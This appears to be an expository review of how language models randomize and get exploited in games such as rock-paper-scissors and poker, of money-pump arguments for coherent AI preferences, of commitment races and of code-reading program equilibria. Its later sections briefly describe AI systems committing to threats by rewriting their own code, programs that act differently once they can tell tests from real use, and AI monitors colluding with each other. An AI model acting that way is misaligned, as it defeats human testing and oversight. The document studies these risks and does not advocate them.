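A model can produce usable randomness without an external tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters and then calculate their choice from it. The models often added up the characters' standard numerical codes, divided the sum and took the remainder. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a model might write the characters x, 7 and Q, whose codes are 120, 55 and 81. These add up to 256, and dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, which could stand for paper.

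This works because adding many slightly biased numbers nearly cancels their biases. Suppose each character's remainder is off by 10 percentage points in total (say, 43% for one remainder and less for the others) and the characters are independent. By Misaki and Akiba's formula, the error is then at most about 0.02 percentage points after five characters. The characters that models write aren't fully independent, but Misaki and Akiba proved a similar result for correlated characters when a more elaborate calculation is used in place of the sum.

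Using the method, the model played 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The programs could see all previous moves, but the model could not. Its average score was close to zero. It did worse when it was only told to choose at random, and it lost consistently with no restriction on how it played.

A stronger exploiter might still have won. The method also needs a model that can do the arithmetic reliably, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) often couldn't. One larger model, QwQ-32B, sometimes used only the first character of its string, so any bias in that character carried over to its choice.

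### Training that makes models predictable

Some of this predictability comes from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. A base model has learned only to continue text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 before and after this step. At each size, all the versions started from the same base model.

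Each version played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against an adversary that could see the model's probabilities for its next move. The adversary always played the gesture that beat the most likely one. The models also played hide-and-seek, choosing among seven hiding places while the adversary searched the most likely one. The table shows wins minus losses per hundred rounds for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

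| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | +33.8 | +51.0 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Tulu, first stage only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | +6.2 |
| Tulu, all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 | +71.4 | +71.4 |

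Tulu is another recipe for the same kind of training. In the first stage, the model imitates example answers, and in later stages it learns from preferences and rewards. The base model did best in every column, and the model trained with the full Tulu recipe did worse than the one trained with only the first stage.

In rock-paper-scissors, the 70B base model lost a net 15 rounds in a hundred, so its exploitability was at least about 0.15 per round. The instruction-tuned version lost a net 50, so it was more exploitable than the 25/60/15 player from earlier.

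Model size had no consistent effect on exploitability. The larger base model was harder to exploit than the smaller one, but the larger version of Meta's tuned model was easier to exploit than the smaller version. West and Potts found that the tuned models became especially predictable after a win or a draw.

The base model is harder to predict because it hasn't learned to settle on one answer, not because it is a better strategist. It was trained to reflect the range of ways a text might continue, and a record of rock-paper-scissors could continue with any of three gestures. The Llama models are old and answered without reasoning first, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

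### Exploiting predictable opponents

A capable player might leave equilibrium to exploit an opponent, but there is little evidence that language models do this well. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play a version of rock-paper-scissors in which beating scissors with rock scores extra, so that the equilibrium is one quarter rock, half paper and one quarter scissors. The models played against two simple programs, and their results were compared with those of people who had played the same programs.

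One program repeated its gesture after a win and switched to the gesture that beats its previous one after a loss. People finished an average of 2.0 wins ahead of it, and the models finished 4.5 ahead. The other program kept its gesture after a loss and switched to the gesture that its previous one beats after a win. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of this program, but the models finished 6.4 wins behind. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, finished 20 wins behind.

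Neither program was designed to exploit its opponents. A player using the equilibrium mix would have broken even on average, while the models lost about 16 points more than they won because their moves followed patterns that happened to lose to the program's rule.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports a more favorable result. GPT-4o made a profit in poker against two of three learned programs that don't aim for equilibrium. A program using CFR+, the algorithm behind Cepheus, beat every language model tested. The paper concludes that large models can exploit non-equilibrium opponents. But an equilibrium player would also profit from opponents who make outright mistakes, so GPT-4o's profit doesn't show that it adapted to them.

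### Losses to a near-equilibrium poker program

Newer language models play full-scale poker far better than older ones. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. The researchers work for the company that sells the program. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools, and a statistical correction removed much of the effect of luck.

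GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per hundred hands. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 16 at its highest reasoning setting. An agent that folded at every opportunity lost 65, less than half as much as GPT-4.

Several of the models' mistakes were basic. GPT-5.3 misread whether its two cards were the same suit in about 2% of hands. In one hand that Provost and colleagues recorded, Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but described its hand as a king and queen with no pair.

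Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tested newer models against the same opponent in April and May. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. They then added a program, designed by experienced poker players, that described the situation, supplied the relevant advice and narrowed the choice to a few reasonable actions. These are some of the results from the two papers:

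| Player | Loss per hundred hands, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Slumbot (a poker program) | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 |
| Expert rules without a language model | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert rules | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 5.7 |

The differences among the best unaided models are mostly within the margin of error. Always taking the first action on the rules' list did exactly as well as GPT-5.5 alone. GPT-5.5 with the rules lost less than half as much, so the rules prevented some of its mistakes, and it chose better among the allowed actions than always taking the first one. These figures don't cover the newer generations of models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

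### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues distinguish two ways to depart from equilibrium. A value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses money even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is using the right actions in the wrong proportions. In the penalty kick, diving right was a value mistake for the keeper, while diving left too often instead of waiting was a frequency mistake.

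A frequency mistake doesn't reduce a player's expected winnings against a fixed equilibrium opponent. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so results against it can reveal value mistakes but not frequency mistakes.

In Kuhn poker, the three-card game used earlier to explain counterfactual regret minimization, a player in the second seat who never bluffs with the jack makes a frequency mistake. An equilibrium opponent still calls some bets with the queen and wins no more than usual, but an opponent who realizes that every bet means a king always folds the queen, saving a chip each time they would otherwise have called.

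GPT-5.3 seems to have a similar weakness. When the other player opened with a raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who knew this could limit their losses by folding whenever GPT-5.3 raised again. Provost and colleagues conclude from such patterns that the models are probably highly exploitable, though they didn't measure exploitability.

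One criticism of the models is that they play each hand too predictably. That matters less in poker than in matching pennies, because hidden cards already make a player's actions partly unpredictable. The more serious problem is that GPT-5.3 had too few weak hands among its raises.

Slumbot lost 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands to GTO Wizard AI, but its 2016 version lost 376 to local best response, a simple exploiter that looks only one action ahead. GPT-5.3 could therefore be very exploitable even though it lost only 16 to GTO Wizard AI.

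It's also unclear whether the expert rules make GPT-5.5 less exploitable. The rules tell the model how often to take each action with its starting cards, but it has no tool for randomizing, and the models in Foster's experiments usually turned such frequencies into a single choice. An opponent could also study the rules, since Li and colleagues have published them.

Tournaments between language models don't fill this gap. In *Poker Arena*, seven models played each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips but came fifth on a combined score for nine poker skills. Winning chips from other models is yet another kind of success, and it depends on how badly those models play.

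### Capability, training and tools

The poker results are good evidence that more capable models make fewer value mistakes. They don't isolate the cause, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 differ in size, training data and training methods. Reasoning probably accounts for much of the improvement. GPT-5.4 lost 18 big blinds per hundred hands at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model playing without reasoning, lost 108. Newer models don't always play better, as GPT-5.4 Nano, which is smaller still, lost 190, more than GPT-4.

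Reasoning doesn't have the same effect on predictability. Foster compared the open-weight models, whose parameters are public, with reasoning switched on and off. With k at 8, two replies from a row player at equilibrium would agree 50% of the time. Qwen3.8's replies agreed 60% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it, and Nemotron's agreement rose from 54% to 94%. Gemma 4 was already at 98% without reasoning. A model that reasons can find an argument for one action, and if it finds the same argument every time, it becomes easier to predict.

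The effects of training and tools are clearer because the researchers changed one thing at a time. West and Potts started from the same base model and found that every kind of further training they tried made it more exploitable in these games. Foster gave the same models a source of randomness and found that they could then follow almost any probabilities they were given, so a developer can largely fix the failure to randomize with one simple tool.

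A model's failure to choose the right mix is harder to fix. A developer who knows the equilibrium can tell the model which probabilities to use and supply the tool, as Foster recommends. But nobody knows the exact equilibrium in a game like no-limit poker, so the model has to judge when its actions need to be unpredictable. Haiku usually judged this correctly in matching pennies and Gemma 4 didn't, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the difference comes from capability or training.

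Researchers could measure a language model's exploitability at poker as they do for other programs, but it would be expensive. Local best response requires knowing what the model would do with each of more than a thousand possible hands. Li and colleagues spent about $0.30 per hand on GPT-5.5. At that price, following a single deal through every hand the model might hold could cost several hundred dollars, and estimating the model's probabilities would require asking it about each hand many times. An opponent that learns from ordinary play would be cheaper, and Provost and colleagues plan to add one to their benchmark to detect frequency mistakes.

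## Arguments that highly capable agents will be unexploitable

Most of the evidence so far comes from particular games. There is also a general argument that a sufficiently capable agent will remove its own weaknesses, whatever game it plays. This argument concerns a different kind of exploitation from the one in game theory, and it doesn't settle how such an agent would respond to threats or to an opponent who can read its code.

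### Money pumps

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility. The premises are that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, that accepting such trades is incompetent, and that developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent. The paper credits the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with outlining the argument in 2008 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, with developing it.

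Expected utility is an expected payoff based on how much the agent wants each outcome and how likely it thinks each one is. An agent can act as if it maximizes expected utility without doing the calculation. It does so whenever its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
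- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that the rest of the gamble is the same.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, and keep B when the risk is large enough.

A money pump is a series of trades that takes advantage of an agent that breaks one of these conditions. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. Suppose it starts with an apple and will pay a penny for any swap it likes:

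| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | 0 |
| Apple for quince | Quince | 1 penny |
| Quince for pear | Pear | 2 pennies |
| Pear for apple | Apple | 3 pennies |

The agent prefers each new fruit to the one it gives up, but it ends with the apple it started with and three fewer pennies. A trader could repeat this until the agent runs out of money.

### Bales's objections

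Bales argues that money pumps don't justify all four conditions, because nobody has found one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might refuse any gamble involving an outcome C, however small the risk. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and also to avoid a risk of one in a billion. The agent avoids the risk in exchange for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, though paying to avoid such a small risk may seem foolish.

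He also doubts that capable agents will avoid every money pump. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because nobody is in a position to exploit these cycles or because voting has other advantages.

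A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. But removing every inconsistency takes effort that developers could spend on something else, and satisfying the conditions exactly can require an impractical amount of computation. An AI system designing its successor might even want to keep an inconsistency, because a system that prefers C to A does not want a successor that pays to swap C for A.

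Even if an agent maximizes expected utility, we cannot predict its behavior from that alone, because any behavior fits some set of wants. The fruit trader, for example, could want a quince at the first step, a pear at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted for three pennies. Predicting what an agent will do also requires an assumption about what it is likely to want.

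Bales accepts the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards maximizing expected utility, mostly in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them. AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion but warns that the push may be too weak to matter. An agent will correct an inconsistency in its preferences only if it can detect the inconsistency, has enough to lose from it, sees the loss as a reason to change, and is able to change its preferences.

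### Preferences with gaps

Bales also cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argued in 2023 that money pumps don't show that AI systems will have complete preferences either. Suppose someone can't rank a house by the sea against a house near their parents. If an extra $1,000 with the sea house wouldn't make them prefer it, they aren't indifferent between the houses, and their preferences are incomplete.

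A money pump for this person has two steps. They start with the sea house and $1,000, and swap both for the house near their parents. Later they swap that house for the sea house alone. Neither swap goes against a preference, but they have lost $1,000.

Thornley argues that such agents can keep the gap and avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. This rule allows the first swap but forbids the second, because by then they have already given up the sea house with $1,000. If their other preferences are transitive and they know which swaps are coming, the rule never makes them act against a preference.

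Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk a needless loss. The theorem about the four conditions doesn't involve losses. The theorems that do either assume completeness or apply only to an agent's beliefs.

One reply is that such a theorem does exist for agents with complete and transitive preferences, so the disagreement is about whether AI systems will have such preferences. Bales points out that Thornley asks whether an AI system will really decide by maximizing expected utility, while Bales himself asks whether the theory is a useful model of its behavior. He suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works for that purpose. Over time, an agent that follows Thornley's rule also behaves more as if its preferences were complete. After the first swap, the person in the example acts as if the house near their parents is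 better than the sea house alone, although they had no such preference before.

### Consistent agents that lose every round

A money pump exploits conflicts among an agent's preferences, but an opponent in a zero-sum game can exploit an agent even if its preferences are consistent.

Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, and meets all four conditions. It believes its opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Paper then has the highest expected payoff (+0.10, compared with 0 for rock and −0.10 for scissors), so the agent will play paper every time as long as it believes this. An opponent who knows what it believes can play scissors and win every round. A slight error in its beliefs makes the agent as exploitable as a player who always plays rock. Learning from its losses may not help, because an opponent can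 also predict an agent that learns, as it can with fictitious play.

Expected utility theory does not require an agent to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, even if the agent believes that all three are equally good. Conversely, a program that plays each with equal probability is unexploitable at rock-paper-scissors, even if a trader could repeatedly take money from it through a cycle of fruit trades.

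Bales also argues that meeting the four conditions does not protect an agent from some kinds of exploitation outside games. Fraudsters can still give it false information, and powerful states and employers can still use threats or economic pressure against it.

### Threats in Chicken

The game of Chicken shows why consistent preferences don't settle how to respond to a threat. These are the payoffs used earlier, with the row driver's first:

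| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can now get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so swerving is the best response, and the driver with no steering wheel gets 4.

A driver with a reputation for giving way therefore invites this treatment. Opponents can commit to going straight, take 4 and leave the driver 1. A driver who has credibly committed never to swerve is in the opposite position, because any opponent who knows this and wants the best remaining outcome will give way. (Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma relies on the same advantage of a fixed strategy over an opponent who adapts.)

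If both drivers commit, they crash and get 0. Suppose each must decide before seeing the other's choice. If the other driver commits with probability q, committing earns 4(1 − q) on average, while swerving earns 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q. Committing is better when q is below 1/2. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomize, each commits half the time, so they crash in a quarter of their games. Each averages 2, although both would get 3 if they always swerved.

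### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, so they respond to a threat the same way whether or not someone created the situation to exploit them. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten others when they expect it to work and give in to credible threats unless doing so would damage their reputation too much.

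These agents have a reason to commit as early as possible, before learning about each other, because an agent that has discovered the other's commitment will adapt to it. Each would benefit if both learned more before committing, but each also wants to commit before the other does. They may therefore make permanent commitments while they still understand little about the situation.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. Years later they meet and end up at war.

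These standards can conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben have $10 to divide, but a rule prevents Ben from keeping more than $5, and both get nothing if they can't agree. The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of their shares, which is $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of the most they could have received. Ann could have received $10 and Ben $5, so she gets $6.67 and he gets $3.33. If Ann insists on $6.67 and Ben on $5, their demands add up to $11.67, which is more than they have. Each is demanding only what they consider fair, but thinks the other is demanding too much.

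Kokotajlo answers the objection that serious threats are fairly rare among people. He argues that an AI system could bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and that its victims might find it harder to retaliate. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify more work on preventing them.

### Refusing unfair demands

Some people who expect capable agents to resist threats think that only a foolish agent would give in to whoever committed first. They propose a response that makes unfair demands unprofitable without always refusing them. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and the responder thinks an even split is fair. If the other person demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, which is less than an even split would have earned.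 If the demand is $8, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/8.

The same rule would often let Ann and Ben reach a deal even though they disagree about what is fair. If Ann demanded $6.67 and Ben thought her fair share was $5, he would accept about three quarters of the time.

The rule deters people who take it into account before making a demand. Someone who has already committed to demanding $8, perhaps hoping to meet people who give in, won't back down, so both sides get nothing about three times in eight. A threatener may have committed to the demand for the same reason the responder committed to refusing.

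Whether an agent does better by refusing to give in therefore depends partly on what kind of opponents it meets. In Chicken, a driver who always gives way gets 1 from every opponent who takes advantage of it. A driver who never gives way gets 4 from opponents who adapt and 0 from those who have already committed to going straight, so refusing earns more on average if fewer than three quarters of opponents have committed. If nobody gains by threatening an agent, it can't be exploited through threats, but they can still do it great harm.

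Kokotajlo's argument applies to agents that look only at future consequences. An agent that refuses unfair demands because they are unfair is outside his definition, and it's unclear which kind advanced AI systems will be. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally proposed that an agent could protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the solution might stop a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

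### Programs that read each other's code

Agents might avoid such conflicts if each could see what the other would do. Suppose two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma once by submitting computer programs, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this game in 2004. In a program equilibrium, neither person could do better by submitting a different program.

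McAfee and Howard had already shown in the 1980s how to make cooperation an equilibrium, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) recounts. Their program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two copies get 3 each, while anyone who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1.

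This kind of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a more robust solution, a program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The paper calls a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. FairBot meets this definition as long as its proof system proves only true statements. It is therefore guaranteed a payoff of at least 1, as is a program that always defects.

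It's less obvious what two copies of FairBot will do, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot."
2. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of P. The proof system can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true."
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
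4. P therefore has a proof. Both copies find it and cooperate.

The argument depends on what the code does, so unlike the program that looks for identical code, FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, where it could have earned more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows the payoff to the program named in each row:

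| | Always cooperate | Always defect | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but no program is best against all possible opponents. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

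### Limits on proof length

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. FairBot still cooperates with itself if it can check long enough proofs, but other results are harder to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that, unlike FairBot, cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. If it checks only proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof that short exists. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

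This program sounds more generous than FairBot, but with a long enough limit two copies of it defect against each other, again because of Löb's theorem, this time applied to defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when this program meets a version of FairBot with the same limit, FairBot defects and this program cooperates.

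Some other match-ups remain unsolved. To predict certain opponents, a program must prove that the opponent's search for a proof will fail, and nobody knows whether this can always be proved within the same length limit.

### What mutual transparency requires

These guarantees depend on each program seeing the code its opponent will really run. Someone who could display FairBot's code while running a program that always defects would get a payoff of 5. Barasz and colleagues say that the perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial and that the proof searches might take impossibly long. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

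Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They proved that if each player can change what their program does without the other noticing, the only outcomes of pure equilibria are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing doesn't solve this problem if the program can tell tests from real use, because its designer could then change how it behaves in real use without affecting the test results.

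They also adapted FairBot to act on probabilities. The new program cooperates if it assigns a probability of, say, at least 90% to its opponent being a program that would provably cooperate. It can be exploited, because the opponent may not be such a program. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues warn that AI systems meant to check each other's work could use the same transparency to collude.

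### When several policies are stable

Two programs with good policies may still fail to cooperate if the policies differ. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld found that four kinds of program, including FairBot and a version of PrudentBot, all cooperate with each other if their settings are suitable. One of the four, which doesn't use proofs, cooperates with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When it meets a copy of itself, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, and both cooperate. It isn't strictly unexploitable, because it also cooperates 1% of the time with a program that always defects.

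However, the Prisoner's Dilemma has many other program equilibria. In one, both programs always defect. Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, describes others in which the programs cooperate only part of the time and defect against any program that doesn't do the same. If two such programs each cooperate with probability 1/2, they average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Both players would prefer the 3 they would get from full cooperation, but a player who submits a different program gets at most 1. Kosoy writes that the players in effect blackmail each other into accepting a poor outcome. Kosoy proposes a way to rule out such equilibria and believes that it leaves only full cooperation in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether it always leads to efficient outcomes in other games is an open question.

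Duclaux and colleagues found a similar variety of equilibria with just eight programs. Some led to full cooperation, some to none, and one to mutual cooperation in 11 out of 18 games. The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common, and every population ended up cooperating fully. This result is encouraging, but it depends on which eight programs they included.

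In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In games like Chicken and the division of $10, they must also agree on who gets more. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot don't resolve such conflicts. Even if Ann's and Ben's programs could read each other's code perfectly, each could prove that the other would never back down, and neither Ann nor Ben would get any of the $10.
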